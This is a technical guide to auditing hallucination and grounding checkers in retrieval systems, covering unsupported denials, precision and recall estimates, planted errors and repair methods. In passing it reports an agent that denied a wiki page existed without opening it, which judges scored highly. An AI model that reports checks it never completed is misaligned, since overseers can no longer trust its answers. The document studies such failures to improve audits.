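| Find its opposite | "Harwick Bridge open throughout 1950" |
| Find incompatible facts | Traffic counts, toll receipts or bus timetables for 1950 |
| Allow for other names | "Harwick crossing", "the county bridge", "Lorne's bridge" |
| Allow for other dates | "January 1950", "winter of 1949–50", "the early fifties" |

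An incompatible fact supports a denial only if it rules out everything the premise could mean. A traffic count for June 1950 shows only that the bridge was open during the count, so the county could still have closed it in March.

FVA-RAG automates the search for counter-evidence. The system first drafts an answer, then writes "kill queries" to find text that would refute the draft. A trained entailment model scores how strongly each new passage contradicts the draft. If any score is 0.5 or higher, the system rewrites its answer using the new evidence. *CounterRefine* (2026) also runs a second search, based on both the question and the draft.

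Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG with GPT-4o on 817 questions about common misconceptions. It answered about 80% correctly, compared with 71% to 74% for two other self-correcting methods limited to the same number of searches. In one comparison, it was right on 124 questions that the other method got wrong, but wrong on 60 that the other method got right. An auditor should therefore read what these searches find before deciding whether it supports the denial.

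The advantage may also be smaller on a private corpus. Many web pages debunk popular myths, but a county archive is unlikely to contain a document denying that the Harwick Bridge closed in 1950. Searching for incompatible facts therefore matters more there than searching for an explicit denial.

If a model writes the opposite claims, they need to be checked. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) searches for each claim and a generated negation of it. In one of its examples, the claim is that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight, and the negation is that 95% are not. The two statements agree, so evidence for the second would not count against the first.

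A passage's rank doesn't show whether it supports or contradicts a claim. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents so that they supported the opposite of an original claim, then compared the search scores of the two versions. Two embedding systems scored the original higher in 56% and 52% of pairs, which is close to chance. A keyword method called BM25 did so in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those with the smallest edits. Because keyword search is more sensitive to changes of wording, it is worth running alongside embedding search, with separate queries for the premise and its opposite. A person or a judge still has to read the results of both. *Reproducing NevIR* (Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) found that only models that read the query and the passages together handled negation reasonably well.

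### Keeping a record of the searches

A denial is supported only if the agent has searched the sources that could contradict it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that was asked whether a page involving a certain employee had been created on a simulated company's wiki on a particular day. The agent said no, but the page existed. It was one of eleven documents the agent was supposed to check, and the agent never opened it. Two language-model judges scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and one praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity that day. The judges saw only the question and the answer, so they could not tell that the check was incomplete.

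For each search, the auditor should record the query, the search method, the corpus version, the parts searched, how many results someone read, and the outcome. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a search that worked and found nothing from one that failed, for example because a database timed out. If a program returns an empty list in both cases, a technical fault will look like evidence of absence.

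The auditor can test the searches on facts known to be in the corpus. If the same procedure finds all of 59 randomly chosen facts, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such facts (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Someone other than the person who chose the facts should write the queries, because anyone who has seen the original wording will find the facts too easily.

### Different verdicts on the 1950 closure

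The Harwick corpus contains only one passage, so the auditor can read all of it instead of relying on searches. These are the verdicts on four statements that an answer might make:

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge was not closed in 1950. | Unsupported | The passage says nothing about 1950 and isn't a complete list of closures. |
| The sources do not record a closure in 1950. | Supported | The whole corpus contains no such record. |
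| The bridge was closed to lorries from 1962. | Supported | The passage says so. |
| The bridge's first closure was in 1962. | Unsupported | The passage doesn't rule out earlier closures. |

The flat denial is true in the invented world, but the system had no evidence for it and would have had none if the bridge had closed. The auditor should flag it as an unsupported denial. A text search would flag both the denial and the absence statement.

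The last two rows are replacement facts, which the auditor checks like any other claim. The third is grounded, but it adds no support to the denial before it. The fourth is worded much like the third, but "first" makes it a claim about every earlier year. Claims with words such as "only", "first" and "never" need the same kind of evidence as a denial.

If the corpus owner adds the county's register for 1930 to 1970, it would support the flat denial if it has no entry for Harwick in 1950. It would also support the claim about the first closure if it lists the 1962 lorry ban as a closure and nothing earlier for the bridge. No other source is needed, because the register starts in 1930, a year before the bridge opened.

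## How often audits are wrong

A checker's flags also need checking, but few teams do this by hand because it is slow. Masimov and colleagues did so for the cardiology audit they published in November 2026, and found that fewer than half of its 606 flags pointed to a real error.

### The cardiology audit

The team prepared 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. 100 questions described a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 asked for facts such as treatment thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered every question from memory, in six or seven sentences and without hedging. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims and received the five guideline passages most similar to each claim. It labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and only refuted claims counted as flagged.

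This differs from an audit of a retrieval system in two ways. The answering model was not given the guidelines, so it probably made more mistakes than it would have with the right passages in its input. The checker also accepted claims that the passages did not address, which a grounding audit should flag.

The team tried four ways of retrieving the evidence. One searched whole records, such as a complete table. The other three searched smaller pieces, such as a single recommendation, from all four guidelines, only the relevant guideline, or only the relevant section. The team ran each method three times, for a total of 1,920 checks (160 × 4 × 3). They had compared every table and figure in the reference text with the original PDFs, so parsing errors can explain few of the results.

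Many flags concerned the same claim, because the checker saw it in several settings and runs. The hand check sorted the flags as follows:

| Finding | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real error (the claim contradicts the guidelines) | 284 | 59 |
| Checker error (the claim agrees with the guidelines) | 235 | 75 |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 18 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
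| Total | 606 | 160 |

Precision was 46.9% overall. It falls to 37% if each distinct claim is counted once, because the checker flagged each real error about five times on average and each claim it misjudged about three times.

In a grounding audit, 87 of these flags would count as correct, because a claim that comes from another source, or from an old version of a guideline, is ungrounded even if it is medically sound. Counting them as correct raises precision to about 61%. The 235 checker errors, 39% of all flags, are false alarms by either standard.

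The hand labels are somewhat uncertain. One of the three authors, a practising internist, reviewed every claim the team had provisionally labelled a real error and moved three to another class. The protocol did not require the same review for claims labelled as checker errors, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

Most of the real errors were small. Wrong numeric thresholds were the most common, at 25 of the 59. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong grade for a recommendation or its evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. Only six cited part of a guideline for something it does not contain.

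### Why the recall figures are too high

In a single run, the checker caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors, depending on the setting. Combining three runs nearly doubled this:

| Evidence searched | Flags | Precision | Known errors caught in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 141 | 44.7% | 42 of 59 (71%) |
| Smaller pieces, all guidelines | 154 | 46.8% | 42 of 59 (71%) |
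| Smaller pieces, relevant guideline | 157 | 45.2% | 43 of 59 (73%) |
| Smaller pieces, relevant section | 154 | 50.6% | 47 of 59 (80%) |

In every setting, more than half of the errors caught turned up in only one of the three runs. Masimov and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models and recommend running the check three times. But their design implies that GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer for each run, and it may not have made the same mistake every time. If so, some apparent misses were answers that did not contain the error. An auditor who checks one finished answer three times should expect a smaller gain, and will also get the false alarms from all three runs.

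Even the combined figures overstate recall, because they leave out any error that the checker missed every time. If there were 20 such errors, the best setting would have caught 47 of 79, or 59%, instead of 80%. It means little that the four settings together caught all 59 known errors, because the team found those errors by reading what the settings had flagged.

To look for missed errors, the internist judged 100 claims that the checker had accepted as supported, without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included 11 claims that a second judge had disputed. After adjusting for this, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

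The checker accepted 14,274 claims, so a 3.2% error rate among them means it missed about 450 errors, compared with the 284 it correctly flagged. On these figures, it caught only about 39% of the errors, though the interval is so wide that the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 75%. The comparison is also rough because the internist judged whether each claim was clinically correct, not whether the guidelines supported it.

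The missed errors were also small. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved evidence would have caught four of the five.

### What a second judge adds

The team then had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same instructions and passages as the first checker. The two models agreed on 74.2% of the claims overall (a kappa of 0.505), but on 96% of the accepted claims and only 63% of the flagged ones. Flagged claims made up two thirds of this sample but at most about 4% of the whole audit, so the models would agree much more often in ordinary use.

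Keeping only the claims that both models flagged would raise precision from 46.9% to 61.1%, but would lose 50 of the 284 real errors. It would also leave in place the false alarms that the models share. Both models flagged 113 claims that the team considered sound, so either the models misapplied the guidelines in the same way or some of the hand labels are wrong.

The second judge was more useful for choosing which accepted claims a person should read. Of the 11 it disputed, three were wrong (27%), compared with two of the other 89 (2%). It might have found more errors if it had not also written the answers, since it may have repeated its own mistakes.

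Agreement between retrieval settings was a weaker signal. When all four settings flagged a claim, it was a real error 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

### When a false alarm changes the answer

Some systems send flagged claims back to a model for correction. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 received each rejected claim with the checker's reason and rewrote the answer, up to three times. The process stopped early if the checker rejected no more claims.

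A false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a checker misreads the Harwick passage and rejects the correct claim that the county paid £150,000. The model has to change something, so it might write £412,000. If the checker accepts the new figure, the process ends with a wrong answer and no flags.

Of the 59 real errors, 38 were properly corrected. But of the 75 sound claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, 15 became errors and 17 became weaker or vaguer. After the rewriting, the checker still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 had been correct all along. The other 49 were real errors, and the correction process had introduced 17 of them.

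Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error, and conclude that the process cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold. This is too optimistic, because they counted only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end and left out the estimated 450 wrong claims it had accepted. If most of those claims survived the rewriting, there was about one for every four final answers.

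Model usage fees for the whole project, including the second judge, came to $51.82, not counting the hours people spent reading 606 flags. An auditor considering automatic correction should first read a sample of flags to find out how many sound claims the checker would send for rewriting.

### Refusals and omissions flagged as hallucinations

A checker can also flag the wrong kind of problem. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline Android medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. To test how closely different models kept to their sources, Ren gave each one 2,989 questions with relevant guideline passages. Lynx, a hallucination-detection model, then compared every answer with its passages.

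Ren puts Lynx's precision between 0.36 and 0.57. Many of the responses it flagged left something out or declined to answer, which may be unhelpful but doesn't involve making anything up. Ren therefore had GPT-5 sort the flags by cause and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations.

The sorting changed the conclusion about a new prompt, which told the assistant to give concrete guidance before referring a patient to a doctor. These are the flags on answers from Gemma 4, the model that Ren chose for the assistant, leaving out a few with no clear cause:

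| Cause of the flag | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported addition | 28 | 55 |
| Omission | 63 | 26 |
| Refusal | 27 | 7 |
| Total | 169 | 132 |

The new prompt led to 22% fewer flags but 25% more hallucinations (99 instead of 79). An auditor who counted only the flags would have concluded that the answers had become more faithful.

These counts also imply a precision of 47% with the original prompt, which is within Ren's range, and 75% with the new one, which is well above it. Precision reached 93% for Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model in the study. Ren's range may come from a separate validation. Because precision varied so much between models and prompts, an auditor should measure it again whenever the system changes.

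Sorting the flags cannot find errors that Lynx missed. To estimate how many it missed, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 unflagged answers for each combination of model and prompt, then scaled up the result. With one prompt, Qwen's hallucination rate was 0.97% based on the sorted flags and 96.0% after this adjustment.

Ren rejects the 96% figure because he thinks it reflects answer length. Qwen wrote long answers, and GPT-5 counted sound medical details as unsupported if they were not in the three passages supplied. But such details are unsupported in a grounding audit, and they also fit Ren's own definition of an unsupported addition. A sample of 50 is too small for a precise estimate, but chance alone cannot explain the gap between 1% and 96%. Lynx more likely let through many additions that GPT-5 would have rejected, in which case 0.97% is far too low as a measure of grounding. No clinician reviewed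 GPT-5's decisions, so no human has checked either figure.

Another 16 flags came from disagreements within the corpus. For instance, one source recommends a repeat dose of emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours, while the World Health Organization's limit is two hours. A model that was given both passages and followed one contradicted the other.

### Testing a checker with planted errors

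Reading the checker's flags measures its precision but doesn't show which errors it missed. One way to study missed errors is to plant errors in sound answers and count how many the checker flags.

In CodeCut's *Stop Treating Your RAG Grounding Score as a Safety Net*, a blogger did this with LettuceDetect, the open-source checker that marks unsupported words. The test used answers to everyday questions from RAGTruth. It compared the checker's performance on the invented passages already in that collection with its performance on sound answers after a single small edit:

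| Answers | Flagged | Flagged before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| With invented passages | 75 of 100 | Not applicable |
| With one number changed | 48 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| With one negation flipped | 17 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Flipping a negation added only four LettuceDetect flags, while changing a number added 32. In one answer, changing the boiling time for potatoes from 15 to 25 minutes raised the suspicion score from 0.000 to 0.010, but a flag requires a score above 0.5. The invented passages were much longer, with a median of 134 characters per answer.

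This is one blogger's test of one model, a small, older version of LettuceDetect, at one threshold. Some of the flipped negations also produced odd sentences, such as "you cannot follow these steps" just before the steps. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) introduces a newer version and reports an F1 of 81.8 on RAGTruth, compared with 79.2 for the large version of the older model. That score covers RAGTruth's usual errors, so it doesn't show whether the newer version detects a missing "not".

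In a larger and more careful test, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (*MedFabric*, 2026) had GPT-4o make a small factual change, usually of a single word, to each of 646 medical answers. One edit changed "with head injuries" to "without head injuries", and another changed a threshold from 60 to 50. A checker that could see evidence caught 58.8% of the flipped negations, about 65% of the swapped names and terms, 76.5% of the changed numbers, and 82.4% of the reversed comparisons, such as "higher" for "lower".

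Flipped negations were again harder to catch than changed numbers. Kwok and colleagues explain that a changed number is either in the passage or not, whereas a flipped negation leaves all the other words in place. The catch rates are higher than the blogger's, but the texts and checkers were too different for a direct comparison.

The evidence mattered more than the size of the edit. The scores below average the F1 for sound answers and the F1 for altered ones, so guessing gives about 50:

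| Judge | Correct passage | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 57.4 | 35.0 |

Both models did worse with a wrong passage than with none, because they relied on it. The researchers chose the wrong passages deliberately, since ordinary retrieval almost always found the right one in this test. Retrieval may fail more often in a larger or messier corpus. An auditor should therefore run planted errors through the audit's own search rather than give the checker the correct passage.

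Not every checker is weakest on negations. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) planted errors in answers about meetings, and its checker caught 93 of 95 statements attributed to the wrong speaker but only 44 of 56 changed numbers.

In a hand-checked sample from *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector that compares numbers missed only one of 88 obvious errors in financial answers. It wrongly flagged seven of 54 sound answers, six of them because of formats such as "$X million". These rates exclude cases on which the two human annotators disagreed. They disagreed on eight cases among the obvious errors, but on 24 and 40 at the study's other two levels, so the detector's results on obvious errors are little guide to how well it catches subtle ones.

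Planted errors can also show whether a checker's score reflects how bad an answer is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) produced five versions of each answer, ranging from an accurate paraphrase to a version full of errors. In an answer about the Declaration of Independence, the mildest change moved its adoption from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and later versions also changed the year and replaced British rule with Spanish. A reliable score should fall with each version. Scores from methods that split the answer into claims followed this pattern better than scores from judges that graded it as a whole, although all the methods compared the answer with a correct one instead of source passages.

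Some planted errors are not errors. Three people with biomedical training reviewed 120 of the pairs in *MedFabric*, and after rechecking the disputed pairs, the team confirmed an error in 85.8% of the 120. Most of the rest contained additions that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, which a grounding audit would still flag. Kwok and colleagues also kept only the edits that had fooled an AI judge, so their set is harder than a random sample of edits.

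For these reasons, the share of planted errors that a checker catches is not an estimate of its recall on real answers, but planting errors is still a good way to find blind spots before an audit. With the Harwick passage, the auditor could change 1962 to 1926, give £412,000 as the county's share, replace Ada Lorne with Ida Lorne, and add "not" to the sentence about lorries. The auditor should also run the checker on the unedited answers, because a checker that flags everything would catch every planted error.

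### Errors in the benchmarks' own labels

A checker's measured precision and recall are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. RAGTruth's original labels missed many errors. RAGTruth++ relabelled 408 of its answers and raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865.

To create the larger RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues had a language model judge all 2,675 answers, and its verdict differed from the original label on 1,546 of them. Two of the authors then reviewed those. They found errors in 676 answers that had none marked, and ended up with 1.68 times as many bad answers as before. About 35% of RAGTruth's test answers were originally labeled bad, so the new share is close to 59%.

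Many of the 3,540 newly marked errors are the kind that a grounding audit checks for. About a quarter (900) involve numbers or logic, such as the "100 passengers and 5 crew" in the outbreak story. In another 286, the model seems to have relied on its training data. For example, one source text named a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the model changed the name to the more familiar "John Doe".

Missing labels make a good checker look worse, because every unlabelled error it catches counts as a false alarm. This probably affected FlowX.AI's comparison of matching with AI judges, which used the original labels. It may also explain some of the 13 supposedly sound answers that LettuceDetect flagged in CodeCut's test.

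The new labels may err in the other direction. The two authors reviewed only the answers on which the language model disagreed with the original label, so an error missed by both the model and the original label would usually stay unmarked. That favours checkers built on similar models, including the team's own. The authors did check 70 of the answers on which the model and the label agreed, and found that more than 98% were right, which means at most one mistake. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 or 7%.

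In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an automatic repair system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as free of errors. Before any repair, three AI judges had classified 74.4%, 78.4% and 97.7% of the same answers as hallucinated. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot show whether the edits damaged good answers or removed errors that the annotators had missed.

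Labels can also be wrong for an audit because they measure something other than what the audit checks. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied the common practice of automatically labelling answers by comparing them with a short reference answer. In October 2026 they published human labels for 900 answers to general questions. The annotators marked an answer as hallucinated only if it contained something false. Two people independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.808.

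AI judges then labelled the same answers under two different instructions. One asked whether the answer was faithful to the reference, and the other whether it was factually correct:

| Judge | Instruction | Correct answers labelled hallucinated, of 499 | Incorrect answers missed, of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithful to the reference | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factually correct | 76 | 47 |
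| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithful to the reference | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factually correct | 54 | 58 |

Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected three quarters of the correct answers, mainly because the answers added true details missing from the short reference. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same instruction much less strictly. So two capable judges can produce very different labels from the same prompt, even when neither misreads the answers.

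GPT-5.4's strict labels may be right for a grounding audit, which should reject details missing from the source even if they are true. Valjakka and colleagues make the same point about retrieval systems. But they collected human labels only for factual correctness, so their study cannot show which judge applies the stricter standard more accurately.

An auditor who labels answers to test a checker should first write down whether a true but unsupported detail counts as an error, with examples. Two people should then apply that rule independently, without seeing the checker's verdicts. If they later review the answers where the checker disagreed with them, they should also review a random sample of those where it agreed. Otherwise, any correction will bring the labels closer to the checker's verdicts and raise its score, even if the original score was accurate.

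## Estimating the true error rate and acting on flags

A raw count of flags includes correct items that the checker flagged by mistake and leaves out errors that the checker missed. An auditor can correct for both by hand-checking some flagged and some unflagged items.

Suppose the Harwick archive has grown, and an auditor checks 1,000 items from the system's answers, each a date, number, name or denial. The checker flags 80. The auditor reads all 80 and finds 40 real errors, then reads 150 of the 920 unflagged items, chosen at random, and finds three more errors.

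| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 80 ÷ 1,000 | 8% |
| Precision | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% |
| Missed errors | 920 × 3 ÷ 150 | About 18 |
| True error rate | (40 + 18.4) ÷ 1,000 | About 5.8% |
| Recall | 40 ÷ (40 + 18.4) | About 68% |

The raw rate is too high here because the 40 false alarms outnumber the 18 missed errors. If the two had been equal, the raw rate would have been correct by chance. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a judge whose 24 mistakes, eight in one direction and 16 in the other, shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points.

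### How wide the interval is

The estimate of 18 missed errors depends on just three errors in the sample. An exact 95% confidence interval for three out of 150 runs from 0.4% to 5.7%, and this uncertainty carries through to the other results:

| Quantity | Fewest missed errors | Best estimate | Most missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged items that are wrong | 0.4% | 2% | 5.7% |
| Missed errors | 4 | 18 | 53 |
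| True error rate | 4.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Recall | 91% | 68% | 43% |

The raw rate of 8% lies inside the interval for the true rate, so the auditor can't be confident that the raw rate is too high.

The usual textbook approximation, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is based on the normal curve and gives −0.2% to 4.2% for the same sample. An error rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found that intervals based on the normal curve often failed to contain the true recall of document searches, including those that lawyers run for court cases. He recommended simulating the likely number of missed documents instead.

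Small samples can also make recall look too high. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it did not retrieve, so its recall is 25%. If someone checks 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimate averages 31%. About one time in 20, the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, and the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to check as few documents as possible.

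These intervals assume that errors occur independently, but one misread passage can cause several errors in the same answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers by resampling whole papers. An auditor can likewise resample whole answers, which will usually give a wider interval.

### When the sample contains no errors

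If a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, a shortcut for solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of bound in *RealCompanion* to check a dataset built from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. A model that had no part in building the dataset audited its labels and flagged serious questions about 443 of 1,530 rows. The team then read 119 unflagged rows by hand and found no defects in the reference answers or the evidence they cited. No more than about 2.5% (3/119) of the unflagged rows are therefore likely to be defective.

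Behnam and colleagues call this a bound on the miss rate, meaning the share of unflagged rows that could be defective (about 27 of 1,087), not the share of defects that the audit missed. Hand reading confirmed between half and three quarters of the flags, depending on the type of row, so the audit found at least about 220 defects and its recall was probably 89% or better.

The same bound would be less reassuring in the Harwick audit. If the auditor had read 119 unflagged items and found no errors, up to 23 of the 920 could still be wrong. Since only 40 errors were found among the flagged items, recall could be as low as 63%.

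### Correcting the rate in later batches

Reading hundreds of items for every batch takes a lot of work. Once the auditor has measured the checker's sensitivity (also called recall) and specificity (the share of sound items it leaves unflagged), they can use a formula to estimate a new batch's error rate from its flag rate. In the Harwick audit, sensitivity is 0.685. The checker flagged 40 of about 942 sound items, so specificity is 0.958.

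Some flags come from real errors and the rest from sound items:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. For the original Harwick batch, the formula just returns 5.8%. If the checker flags 10% of the next batch, the estimate is about 9%. This one-quarter rise in flags raises the estimated error rate by about half because the formula attributes most of the extra flags to real errors.

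The formula can fail in several ways.

**A flag rate below the false-alarm rate gives a negative error estimate.** The Harwick checker flags about 4.2% of sound items. If it flagged only 3% of a batch, the estimated error rate would be −1.9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative results with zero, but an auditor should not report that zero as proof that there are no errors, because the specificity estimate may be poor. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero because the specificity estimate relied on only three labels.

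When a checker barely distinguishes errors from sound items, sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, so the correction formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable. For example, one judge in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* flagged 737 of 740 answers with marked errors, but also 172 of 176 answers without any. Its denominator is about 0.019, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the corrected rate by more than 50 points.

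If a checker never flags anything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed conversations only for crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the notes. An auditor who gets no flags should plant an obvious error and check that it reaches the final count.

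The correction formula still works if errors become more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But if the new batch contains more unsupported denials, which the checker tends to miss, sensitivity will fall and the corrected error rate will be too low.

The interval for a corrected rate must also allow for uncertainty about the checker's accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one of their examples, a judge correctly classifies 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even if it grades an unlimited number of answers, an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 hand-labelled examples. They suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

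### Separate rates for denials, numbers and names

A checker with an overall recall of 68% could handle numbers well but miss most bad denials, so the auditor samples each type separately. Suppose that the 150 unflagged Harwick items the auditor read were 91 dates or numbers, 46 names and 13 denials. Two of the three errors were denials. Thirteen denials are too few for a good estimate, but there are only 80 unflagged denials in total, so the auditor reads the other 67 and finds ten more errors.

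| Type | Items | Flags | Real errors flagged | Unflagged items read | Wrong | Estimated missed errors | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and numbers | 610 | 50 | 30 | 91 of 560 | 1 | 6 | 83% |
| Names | 290 | 10 | 6 | 46 of 280 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Denials | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 of 80 | 12 | 12 | 25% |

The total is still about 18 missed errors, but two thirds of them are denials. The 100% recall for names is unreliable because, by the rule of three, up to 6.5% of the unflagged names could be wrong. That would mean 18 missed errors and a recall of 25%.

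The auditor must weight each type by its size when combining the results. After the extra reading, 13 of the 217 unflagged items read were wrong, or 6%. The auditor read so many denials that applying this rate to all 920 would give 55 missed errors instead of 18. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), an audit of the reference answers in a database benchmark, reviewers judged 54.8% of the sampled answers in a suspect group defective and 20.0% in a comparison group, but weighting all three groups by size gave an overall rate of 17.5%.

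To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the auditor should read more items from types that are large or have mixed results. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes each type's share of the sample proportional to

number of items × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the error rate for that type. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates these rates in advance from a judge's scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a pilot sample of ten items per type instead, and adds half an error and half a correct item to each result. Without that adjustment, a type with no errors in its pilot would appear to need no more checking.

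Neyman allocation is designed to estimate the overall error rate precisely, so it can sample too few answers of a small type to estimate that type's own rate usefully. If the report will give a separate error rate for denials, the auditor should set a minimum sample for them before allocating the rest.

### Measuring recall with planted errors

Real errors are rare among unflagged items, so measuring recall by sampling takes a lot of reading. Planting errors is quicker because the auditor knows where they are. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a way to do this with medical answers. Two models must agree on which kinds of error could occur in an answer, and a third inserts one and lists its edits. A program then confirms that the list accounts for every change, and a judge checks that the intended error is present and the text still reads well.

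Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured the difference in a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers with low confidence scores. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld every answer with a wrong number, a nonexistent table or one of two other errors that fixed rules could detect. For the four kinds that needed a judge, it withheld between 70% and 90%. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself.

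Even the results for planted errors overstate how well the system catches errors, because it withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before the errors were added.

Overstating a checker's recall makes the audited system look more accurate than it is. If the Harwick checker's recall were estimated at 0.85 from planted errors, the correction formula would give an error rate of 4.6% instead of 5.8%. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a detector's score as dependent on both the detector and the test set, which is a good reason to report recall separately for planted and real errors.

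### What to do with a flag

A flag can lead to human review, removal, rewriting or refusal. The right choice depends on what is wrong, as these answers based on the original Harwick passage show:

| Answer | Problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "It was closed to lorries from 1926." | The passage gives 1962. | Correct the year and check the sentence again. |
| "It opened in 1931 and has six arches." | The passage does not mention arches. | Remove the arches and keep the date. |
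| "The bridge was not closed in 1950. It was closed to lorries from 1962." | The passage does not support the denial. | Change the denial to "The sources do not record a closure in 1950." |
| "It was closed in 1950 for repairs." | The whole answer is unsupported. | Withhold it and say that the sources do not record a closure. |

Without the denial in the third row, the answer would be grounded, but the user might still believe that the bridge was closed in 1950.

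Human review is safest where precision is low. Only four of the 20 flagged denials in the invented audit were real errors, so automatic repair would change 16 correct denials. Repairs also need checking because they can introduce new errors, as they did in the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues.

Refusing to answer because of minor flags can withhold many correct answers. Venkat and Anjali's system withheld 35.7% of correct answers, partly because a single unsupported remark in the commentary was enough for it to withhold an answer. This rule applied to 30% of answers, and 71.9% of those gave the right result. The remark is still an error in a grounding audit, but removing it would be better than withholding the answer.

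They then designed a rule based mainly on whether five attempts at the same question agreed, and tested it on a second benchmark. It withheld 8.8% of correct answers, compared with 49.0% under the old rule. But it caught fewer wrong answers, 35.6% instead of 54.8%, so part of the improvement came from withholding fewer answers.

### Three ways to repair an answer

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from August 2026, compared deleting faulty claims with two ways of replacing them. A detector had flagged 916 answers from RAGTruth. A program split them into 7,926 claims, and a checker marked 3,014 for repair. The first method deleted each marked claim, the second tried to replace it with the most similar piece of source text, and the third had a model rewrite it. If a replacement failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler method, with deletion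 as the last resort.

Three AI judges then looked for unsupported content in the results:

| Method | Claims kept | Flagged by Qwen | Flagged by Llama | Flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

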